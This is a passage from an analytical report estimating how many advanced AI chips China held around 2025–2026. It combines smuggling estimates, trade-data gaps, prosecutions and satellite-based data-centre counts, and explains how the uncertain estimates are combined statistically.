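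Epoch AI's own calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. Its median for this side is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the simple version comes fairly close.

### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI assumed a median detection rate of 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% (a note to the study gives 60% as the top). It drew on estimates that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, not on data about chips. It argued that detection should be higher for chips than for goods such as drugs, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier sales. This is a reasonable argument against a rate as low as 2%, but it gives little help in choosing between 10% and 40%.

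A single detection rate also averages over different kinds of smuggling. Investigators probably have a better chance of finding a large scheme that bought from an American company than a chain of small traders. Two cases dominate the known total, so finding or missing one more scheme of that size would change the rate a lot.

Serial numbers offer a way to measure the rate. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used them to trace a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). If investigators could read the serial numbers on a random sample of restricted chips in China, the share from known cases would indicate how much of the smuggling they had already detected. Nobody has published such a sample, though an intelligence agency might have one.

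### Chips on sale inside China

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI made this estimate following Grunewald and Fist's method. Reporters in 2024 found 70 to 100 sellers advertising restricted chips. Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. It assumed that a seller generally handles between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

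For example, 75 sellers handling 1,600 chips each per year would move 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, because some buyers arrange their own imports, so the total in this example rises to roughly 146,000.

Epoch AI also allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in those months and that one dealer sold almost $400 million of them.

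The width of the estimated range depends on how much sellers' volumes rise and fall together. Assuming they vary independently makes the range unrealistically narrow, because high and low values cancel out, while assuming every seller has the same volume makes it unrealistically wide. Epoch AI's model falls between these assumptions, with a shock common to the whole market and further variation for each seller. It gives a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

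### Combining the two and avoiding double counts

Adding these estimates would count the same chips twice, once when they left the supply chain and again when they were on sale in China. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists, and an unknown part of the Financial Times's $1 billion may be servers from the Supermicro case. Epoch AI instead averaged the two simulations, with more weight on the first because indictments give specific quantities. The resulting published estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

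Averaging the two sides narrows the range because unusually high draws seldom occur on both at once. This narrowing is justified if the two sides' errors are independent, but they share some cases and rely on many of the same news reports, so the true range is probably somewhat wider. The bottom of the range happens to be close to the 282,000 H100e total from allegations, but that total is not a proven minimum.

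Double counting can occur within the list of cases too. In *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*, Mohan relays a Bloomberg report that some servers at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed had first gone to Aperia, another Singaporean company. Epoch AI lists Aperia separately, with 10,000 chips, so those servers may be counted twice, though any overlap would be small.

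### What moves the upper bound

On the supply side, the detection rate matters most. In the simple calculation above, lowering it from 25% to 10% adds about 900,000 H100e, while accepting every allegation in full and keeping the rate at 25% adds only about 500,000. On the resale side, the upper bound comes from the possibility that sellers are both numerous and large. At the extreme, 150 sellers with 12,000 chips each would handle 1.8 million chips a year.

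The mix of chips has a smaller effect. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 280,000 chips in 2025 and that about half were Blackwells, making the year's total equivalent to 480,000 H100s (480,000 H100e). If all of them had been H100s, the total for both years would fall from about 660,000 to about 440,000.

It is hard to judge how much a new smuggling case should raise an estimate. ChinaTalk raised its simulation's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro news alone. But an estimate that assumes three quarters of smuggling is undetected already includes chips that later cases may reveal, so adding four times the chips in each new case would overcount.

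In the largest recent allegation, the technology news site The Information reported in November 2026 that a network including Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is true, the lower end of Epoch AI's range should rise considerably. The effect on the upper end is less clear, because the discovery would increase the share of smuggled chips that had been detected but also show how much earlier investigations had missed.

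### Why the earlier estimates are lower

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. This can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's figure of 660,000, which covers two years and is measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). The table gives medians, mostly from Epoch AI's comparison.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
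| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 is only about a quarter higher than Grunewald and Fist's. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch AI assumed that 83% of that year's smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while Grunewald and Fist assumed about 67% and included more of the older A100s. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100e. Using Epoch AI's conversion would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

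Grunewald and Fist also used a different method, modelling two smuggling routes instead of scaling up a list of diversion cases. The main route was a grey market of small sellers, a model Epoch AI later adopted. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies in Southeast Asia, buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year for each, and send at least 40% of them to China. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20% chance that this second route operated alongside the first in 2024. Megaspeed would be an example of it if the allegations are correct.

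Grunewald and Fist's 90% range for 2024 runs from about 17,000 to 772,000 chips, while Epoch AI's runs from 66,000 to 440,000. As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Server listings had an average stock of about 1,200 chips and single-card listings about 400, which implies around 100,000 chips in all. Some listings were probably fake, and large deals would rarely appear on such sites.

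The three estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from them.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Trade statistics can show signs of smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. Analysts compare the exporting country's records with the importing country's, a method known as mirror statistics. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI described the gap as consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

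Smuggling could plausibly produce such a gap because a smuggler has to deceive customs in Malaysia, while the buyer in China, where the trade in these chips is legal, has less reason to lie. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian officials seized 72 servers in June 2026 and 30 in October, all of which the shippers had declared as ordinary electronics or computer parts.

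The gap also has innocent explanations. Customs services usually record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to China through Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. According to the market research firm TrendForce (2025), Supermicro's new plant in Johor, Malaysia, could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and the Taiwanese company Wiwynn also assembles racks there.

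The two countries may also classify the same machine under different product codes, or Malaysia may leave out goods that only pass through its free-trade zones. Freight costs and transit times create small differences but could not explain a sixfold one. Some of the servers may have had ordinary processors or H20s, which were legal until April 2025. An analyst could test the Hong Kong explanation by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong were large enough to account for the difference.

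If the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled AI hardware, it would represent roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, based on prices of $25,000 and $18,000 per H100e derived from Epoch AI's figures for the Aperia and Supermicro cases. That is a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median for all smuggling, which seems plausible for one route. Adding it to that median could count some chips twice, because many of the known cases also went through Malaysia.

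Records that name the chips are more specific but cover very little of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. Even these shipments can be ambiguous at first, since chips can legitimately go to Vietnam for testing, as Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* points out.

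### What prosecutions can prove

Criminal cases provide the best evidence that particular schemes existed, but their headline sums are a poor guide to how many chips reached China. In the Supermicro case, the headline figure of $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the front company bought. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, although prosecutors claim that most of the servers the front company ordered at the defendants' direction went there. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief by a Washington think tank, notes that the indictment charges three people and does not name Supermicro.

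The number of smuggled chips may remain uncertain even after a guilty plea. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its founder admitted in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 4,000 to 6,400 chips. Epoch AI counted 1,776, the number that probably reached China based on the plea deal.

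Later cases add to the evidence that smuggling continued. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over a scheme to smuggle 74 servers. In October, American prosecutors charged the owner of a computer supplier, Earthmade, with conspiring to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Both cases are still allegations. Analysts need the shipment dates before adding the servers to a stock estimate, and they should leave out seized goods, such as the servers in Malaysia, because those never arrived.

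Prosecutors may charge suspected smugglers with an offense that does not depend on where the chips ended up. In early 2025 Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of servers sent to Malaysia. Singapore does not enforce unilateral US export controls, so its prosecutors charge people with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers. A conviction would show that the supplier was deceived, but not necessarily that the servers went to China.

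A rise in prosecutions does not show that smuggling has risen. It could equally mean that investigators have more staff or better leads and so detect a larger share of smuggling.

### What the denials are worth

Nvidia has repeatedly rejected claims of large-scale smuggling. It told the Financial Times in July 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that a Blackwell system is hard to smuggle because it weighs nearly two tons. Weight is an obstacle, but the rack in Shanghai was one of these systems, and the dealers in the Financial Times report sold units about the size of a large suitcase.

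Nvidia knows what it sold and to which direct customers, but it may not see later resales. Grunewald and Fist point out that US law gives exporters little reason to look, because they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. There is also evidence that Nvidia's own controls failed. The New York Times found that $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached a Megaspeed subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, months after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on an internal block list, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. The records behind this finding do not show that the subsidiary sent any of the hardware to China.

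Megaspeed's denial is more specific. The company says that American and Malaysian officials and Nvidia all inspected its sites and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. An inspection shows that the chips it counts are present that day, but Grunewald and Fist describe a broker who rented space in a Malaysian data centre, kept 2,400 H100s there in case Nvidia came to inspect, and shipped them to China some weeks later. Inspectors would have to return and check the same serial numbers to rule that out.

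Chips that are missing from a data centre may still be in storage. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* reports that in 2024 a US official found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes at a Megaspeed site. According to Sostav's *Megaspeed, оказавшаяся в центре скандала, заключила контракты на $13,3 млрд*, Reuters later examined 110 of Megaspeed's internal contracts, worth $13.3 billion, and found no record of equipment arriving in China. One of the customers was a subsidiary of Alibaba.

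If Megaspeed's missing chips are in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies rent them, they count as rented compute. Reclassifying them would lower the estimate of chips physically in China by up to 111,000 H100e but leave the combined total unchanged, unless an analyst had already counted them in both categories.

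## Finding chips at data centres: imagery, power use and secret sources

Sales and customs records show how many chips exist and roughly which country they went to, but rarely which building they run in. The second way to count chips is to find data centres, estimate how much electricity each can deliver to its computers, and work out how many chips that could run. A smuggled chip needs as much power and cooling as a legal one, so this method can detect chips with false paperwork. It covers many of the same chips as the supply-side estimates, so analysts can compare the two totals but not add them.

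### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the most detailed public account of the method. Epoch's researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports or social media, then examine satellite images of it. They look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack.

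The cooling equipment matters most, because almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type, size and fans. The researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

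Two divisions then lead to the number of chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server and network overhead)

IT power is the power available to the computers. The cooling overhead is included because the cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. The second overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around each AI chip.

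Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes that a site's total power is 1.2 times its IT power at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. At 1.4, about 71 MW of a 100 MW site's power reaches the computers. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 for many servers, giving 1.22 kilowatts (kW) per chip. The site could therefore run about 59,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses nearly the same power per chip, about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s.

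But the image does not show that the chips are H100s. The same 71 MW could run any of these:

| Chips at the site | Power per chip, with overheads | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2.09 kW | 34,000 | 85,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.22 kW | 59,000 | 59,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.38 kW | 52,000 | 40,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.70 kW | 103,000 | 15,000 |

The Nvidia rows apply the factor of 1.74 to rated powers of 1,200, 700 and 400 watts. The Huawei row uses the ratio in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, which estimates 123,000 H100e on 221 MW of IT power at a site in Inner Mongolia. The estimate differs more than fivefold depending on whether the chips are assumed to be H20s or B200s.

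Epoch AI uses a site's owner and opening date to narrow down which chips it might hold. It assumes that chips start running about three months after they are sold, so a Google site that opened in early 2026 probably holds TPU v6e and v7 chips. This method should work less well in China, where a large company could have bought H20s, Ascends and smuggled Blackwells in the same year.

### Idle capacity and other errors

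Data centres rarely use their full capacity, and the right correction depends on which measurement the estimate is based on. An estimate from cooling capacity gives the number of chips in a full building, so it is too high if some racks are empty. For Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies a reported occupancy of about 76% for the surrounding development zone. The same correction would reduce the 59,000 H100s in the example to 45,000.

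Estimating from electricity use has the opposite problem. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site that draws 70 MW on average could therefore have a capacity of 88 to 117 MW. Dividing the average draw by the full power of each chip would undercount the chips by 20–40%.

The cooling model also adds error. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for the example means 42,000 to 82,000 H100s. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's results with another figure, they were 77% to 118% of that figure. However, it had tuned the model partly on those same cases, so the model may do worse on new ones.

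Larger errors come from misreading the equipment. Epoch AI's model at first gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for the building, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside.

Documents help a great deal in estimating a data centre's power use. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. They gave figures from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. American permits often state the number and size of the backup generators, but an analyst studying Inner Mongolia will usually have less evidence.

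### Watching a site over time

A series of satellite images can show when chips probably started running. At Horinger, Huawei began clearing land in three zones in October 2023, but only two later got enough cooling for AI. In March 2026, one building there had its cooling towers, but no water vapour was visible above them and a crane was still overhead, so Epoch AI did not count it as running at full capacity. By May, the fans showed the coloured streaks that moving objects cause in satellite images, and cars were parked outside.

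That building raised the campus estimate from 19,000 to 41,000 H100e, and another raised it to 81,000 in August. By then, an estimate based on the March image would have been too low by a factor of four. These signs show that the cooling is running, which is good evidence of working computers but not of how many racks are full.

Images are less useful once construction ends, because a company can replace its chips without changing the outside of the building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will grow from 199,000 H100e on 237 MW to 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in 2028. Electrical power would rise by two thirds and computing power 4.5-fold, presumably because of newer TPUs. An image could show the extra cooling, but not the new chips.

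Images can also test official claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares them with announcements about a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer said in April 2025 that the steel structure was complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. Negotiators could test a state's declaration in the same way, at least for the sites it lists.

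### How much compute analysts have located

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites at 15% of the world's 20.2 million H100e, but those two figures come from different dates. The 15% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e when the world total was roughly 15 million. The same sites would be about 12% of 20.2 million. Either way, the low share is weak evidence of how much a search can find, because Epoch AI deliberately chose only very large sites.

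The catalogue has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026. By 6 November Epoch AI put it at 45%, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. Later that month the catalogue listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. The denominator is Epoch AI's own estimate of chip sales, so any error in that estimate carries over to the coverage percentage.

Most of the other 55% is probably not hidden. Epoch AI mainly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and gives priority to the largest. It acknowledges that the many data centres under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

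Coverage of China seems much thinner. Horinger and Ulanqab together hold about 204,000 H100e, or 11% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated were in the country that spring. Even at Ulanqab, Epoch AI can only say that ByteDance possibly owns and uses the chips.

Ranking sites by power would also overstate China's computing power. Horinger has 18% of the IT power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, but only 7% of its computing power.

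### How small a site can satellites reveal?

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to establish how small a data centre must be to go undetected by outsiders. Their conclusions rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Site | Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e | Satellites detect it reliably | Test of one image classifier |
| About 1,000 H100e | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings | Equipment designs, building surveys and four missed sites |
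| About 100 H100e | Nothing distinctive to see | Equipment designs and building surveys |
| 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, actively concealed | Nobody can rule it out | Judgement |

The test used a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure depends on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

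Searching a whole country for data centres is also harder than recognising one in an image, because a program that never misses a large site might still flag thousands of warehouses. The Federation of American Scientists considers visible-light imagery poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, since even very large ones can look generic. Epoch AI's experience is a little more encouraging. Its researchers found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi, by scanning images of the county, knowing only that Amazon had built there, and they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. But in both cases they already knew roughly where to look. The 10 MW limit seems sound for checking a suspected location but optimistic for searching all of China.

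For smaller sites, Koopmanschap and Barten look at cooling equipment. A 10,000 H100e site needs large cooling towers but could fit in about 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Sites with fewer chips use the same cooling equipment as many ordinary buildings. The argument is plausible, but it relies on a survey of American buildings in 2018.

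The limit in H100e also depends on which chips a site uses. At Epoch AI's estimated ratios, 10 MW of IT power supports about 12,000 H100e in Abilene but only about 5,600 with the Huawei chips in Ulanqab. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold annual improvement in chip performance per watt. If that continues, a site just under the limit in two years will hold about 2.5 times as much computing power as one today.

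Electricity records could help, because data centres draw steady power day and night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. A rival government would also need the local utility's cooperation to get the records. Thermal images from space don't require that cooperation, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can produce them at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Their use for finding AI chips is still largely untested.

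The range for concealed sites is the least certain of these figures. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the subject needs more research and that hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult. They also suggest a rough limit of about a million H100e on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that all but about a million could be traced. The limit is weak because a state could hide chips that belong to a well-known company.

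### What people, intercepts and purchase records add

People with inside knowledge can reveal what an image of a data centre cannot, such as which chips it will use and for what purpose. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed people, that the Chinese company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them to run its models, not to train them. At about half an H100 each, the chips would equal around 80,000 H100e. The project is designed for about a gigawatt, but these chips would need only part of that, so an estimate based on its eventual power capacity would have been far too high. However, the chips are only planned, and their delivery depends on Huawei's production.

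Purchase records can reveal sites that nobody has photographed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so their suppliers' documents could expose a hidden one. Many organisations hold such documents. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the commercial intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, identifies 856 organisations involved in China's data-centre expansion.

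The same report shows why counting announcements is risky. It cites more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024, and finds over 750 exaflops of projected capacity, compared with an official target of 105 exaflops for 2025.

Whistleblowers may matter most for small sites. Baker and colleagues think they could be effective even if a state spread its AI work over relatively small clusters, and Scher and Thiergart note strong precedents for whistleblower programmes. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful, because a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces. Both views may be right, since the staff of one small site know only about that site, but an official who allocates chips across a whole programme could reveal all of its sites. Nobody has published data on how often such sources succeed.

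Even less is public about intercepted communications. They could presumably provide orders, delivery addresses or internal inventories, and an inventory would be more useful than any number of images. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a site intercepts could reveal. With any secret source, analysts have to allow for mistakes and deliberate deception. They also need a detection rate to get from one tip to a national total, as they do with smuggling cases.

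### Tracking chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that an agreement should rely mainly on tracking chips, first because large training runs may no longer need large buildings. If developers learn to train a model across distant sites, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each could replace one with 100,000. This might cost more, but at a price a state would accept. Each site would need about 6 MW, which is below the limit Koopmanschap and Barten later gave for detection by satellite.

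Spreading hidden chips across more sites gives investigators more chances to find a site. If a state split 100,000 chips evenly across 20 sites, and investigators had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. That might be enough to prove a violation, but not to count the chips, because on average they would find only two sites and 10,000 chips. The chances may also not be independent, since a state that hides one site well will probably hide the others in the same way.

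Their second reason is that most data centres are not used for AI. In 2024 they cited an estimate that non-AI computing used more than 80% of data-centre power. Monitoring every large data centre would mean visiting many irrelevant buildings, some of which run classified government systems. This objection has probably weakened as AI's share has grown. The Horinger images also suggest that analysts can rule out some buildings by their cooling alone.

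The third reason is that fewer than 20 factories make the processors for AI chips, so monitors could record new chips at the source. This argument is strong for chips that have not been made yet, but much weaker for those already sold. The records for a smuggled server end with a false buyer, and monitoring factories now will not show where it went. Scher and Thiergart's plan for existing chips begins with declarations and physical inspections, which require visiting buildings. They conclude that an agreement should monitor both chips and data centres, but that chips are the more reliable target.

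Evidence from data centres should count for more when estimating the stock of chips that predates tracking, because it can expose an error that supply records cannot. If analysts found more chips in operating data centres in China than the supply estimates allow, those estimates must have missed some production or smuggling. Finding fewer would be only weak evidence that the estimates were too high, because the remaining chips could be in small sites, in storage or in a large building that nobody has examined.

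## Combining the estimates into one range

A negotiator needs a single range, but the methods described so far produce several separate counts. Analysts can add the estimates for legal purchases, domestic production and smuggling because they cover different chips. The data-centre counts overlap with these estimates, as does the gap in Malaysian trade figures that Juniewicz describes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, so both serve only as checks.

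### Why medians and range ends don't add up

Adding estimates requires care, even when a sum is appropriate. Epoch AI estimated smuggling in 2024 and 2025 separately, then simulated the two-year total, which differs from the sum of the two annual estimates.

| Smuggled H100e | Low end | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 64,000 | 159,000 | 419,000 |
| 2025 | 189,000 | 480,000 | 1,289,000 |
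| Simple addition | 253,000 | 639,000 | 1,708,000 |
| Epoch AI's simulated total | 294,000 | 663,000 | 1,593,000 |

The simulated range is narrower because the two years are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction. Each has a 5% chance of falling below its low end. If the errors are independent, the chance that both do is 5% of 5%, or 1 in 400.

The median moves because each year's distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of high values, so the true figure can be far above the estimate. When that happens in one year, it outweighs an ordinary shortfall in the other, and the total exceeds 639,000 more than half the time. Means can be added whatever the shape of the distributions, and so can variances (the average squared distance from the mean) if the errors are independent.

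If the errors in the four parts of ChinaTalk's national total were fully independent, its range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e would shrink to roughly 2.3 to 4.1 million.

### A distribution for smuggled chips

To simulate a total, an analyst has to choose a distribution for each part. The normal distribution (the ordinary bell curve) works for an estimate that could be too high or too low by about the same amount. It doesn't work for the amount smuggled, which can't be negative. A bell curve centred on Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e with a high end of 1.6 million would have a low end of minus 280,000.

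A lognormal distribution avoids this. It treats errors as ratios, so that half the median is as likely as double, and it never falls below zero. It also suits the way Epoch AI made the estimate, by multiplying and dividing several uncertain numbers, because products of many independent factors tend towards this shape. Fitting a lognormal to the two ends of Epoch AI's range takes two steps:

median = √(290,000 × 1,600,000) ≈ 681,000

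spread = ln(1,600,000 ÷ 290,000) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.52

The 1.645 appears because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. The fitted median is only 3% above Epoch AI's, which suggests the shape is about right.

### China at the end of 2025

Epoch AI says that nearly 300,000 smuggled H100e would be about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a total of about 1.2 million from those two sources. For illustration, we can assume that the uncertainty in this total follows a bell curve, with a 90% range of plus or minus 15%, or 1.02 to 1.38 million.

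Each round of the simulation draws one random value for this part and one for smuggling, then adds them. One round might draw 1.1 million and 405,000, for a total of about 1.5 million. Another might draw 1.25 million and 1.14 million, for a total of about 2.4 million. After many rounds (ChinaTalk used 200,000 for its smuggling model), the analyst sorts the totals and finds the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

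The result is a median of about 1.9 million H100e in China, with a 90% range of about 1.45 to 2.8 million. Smuggled chips would be about a fifth of the total at the low end of Epoch AI's range and more than half at the high end.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Its standard deviation is about 434,000 H100e, against 109,000 for the other part. Squaring these gives variances of 188 billion and 12 billion, so smuggling supplies 94% of the total. Better sales data would therefore barely help:

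| Assumption | 90% range, million H100e | Width |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.45 to 2.82 | 1.37 |
| Legal purchases and production known exactly | 1.49 to 2.80 | 1.31 |
| Legal purchases and production uncertain by 25% | 1.39 to 2.84 | 1.45 |
| Spread of the smuggling estimate halved | 1.59 to 2.29 | 0.70 |

The third row matters because 15% may be too optimistic. ChinaTalk's ranges for legal imports and domestic production imply that their sum could be about 25% too high. Smuggling would still account for 85% of the variance. An agency with a fixed budget would do better to spend it on a random sample of serial numbers from Chinese data centres than on a perfect record of Nvidia's sales.

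If the deal also counts compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at 600,000 to 1.8 million, the median rises to about 3.0 million, with a 90% range of about 2.3 to 4.2 million. Smuggling then accounts for 55% of the variance and rented compute for 42%. The uncertainty about rented compute is much easier to reduce because cloud companies already have the records.

### Reconciling the published totals

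Public figures for China around the end of 2025 run from 1.1 to 2.8 million H100e. Most of the difference comes from what each includes.

| Million H100e | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| Other Chinese designers | – | 0.20 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Subtotal, mostly in China | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Rented abroad | – | 1.03 |
| Total | 1.78 | 2.84 |

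Koopmanschap and Barten take the 1.12 million from Epoch AI's owners data. ChinaTalk's second article on the subject rounds the last total to 2.7 million, although the parts add up to slightly more than 2.8 million.

The two subtotals agree partly by luck, because ChinaTalk's lower smuggling estimate offsets its inclusion of chip designers that Epoch AI leaves out. Combining Epoch AI's smuggling figure with ChinaTalk's other figures gives 2.0 million, which matches Epoch AI's customs-based share of about 10%.

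Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes its Chinese estimates as excluding smuggled chips, but Epoch AI's changelog records that it added them on 30 April 2026. Anyone who repeats this sum by adding 660,000 to a figure downloaded after that date would count the smuggled chips twice.

A newer estimate is much higher, mainly because it covers a later date. The Institute for Progress puts China's compute at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026, including about 1 million accessed through foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That leaves 3.6 million in China, 1.7 million more than the median for the end of 2025. Huawei's expected 2026 output (880,000) and another year of smuggling at the 2025 rate (480,000) would account for 1.36 million of the increase. Legal imports of H200s and chips from smaller Chinese designers could supply the rest, so the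 two estimates are compatible if the newer one counts chips through about the end of 2026.

China's official figures are lower. The industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), and 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026) gives 2,592 for the end of September. If these count 16-bit operations, they convert to about 2.2 and 2.6 million H100e. The shortfall of about a million against the Institute for Progress's estimate could come from smuggled chips, private clusters that officials don't count, or error in either estimate. Chinese sources also differ from one another. A projection by the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur, reported in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in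 2026*, implies 1,371 exaflops for 2025, 14% below the 1,590 attributed to a government speech.

### Estimating the stock from demand

ChinaTalk also tried a completely different approach, which was to estimate how much computing China's AI services need and infer how many chips must exist to supply it. The author of ChinaTalk's demand-side article worked separately from the author of the supply-side one, and they compared results only at the end. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e:

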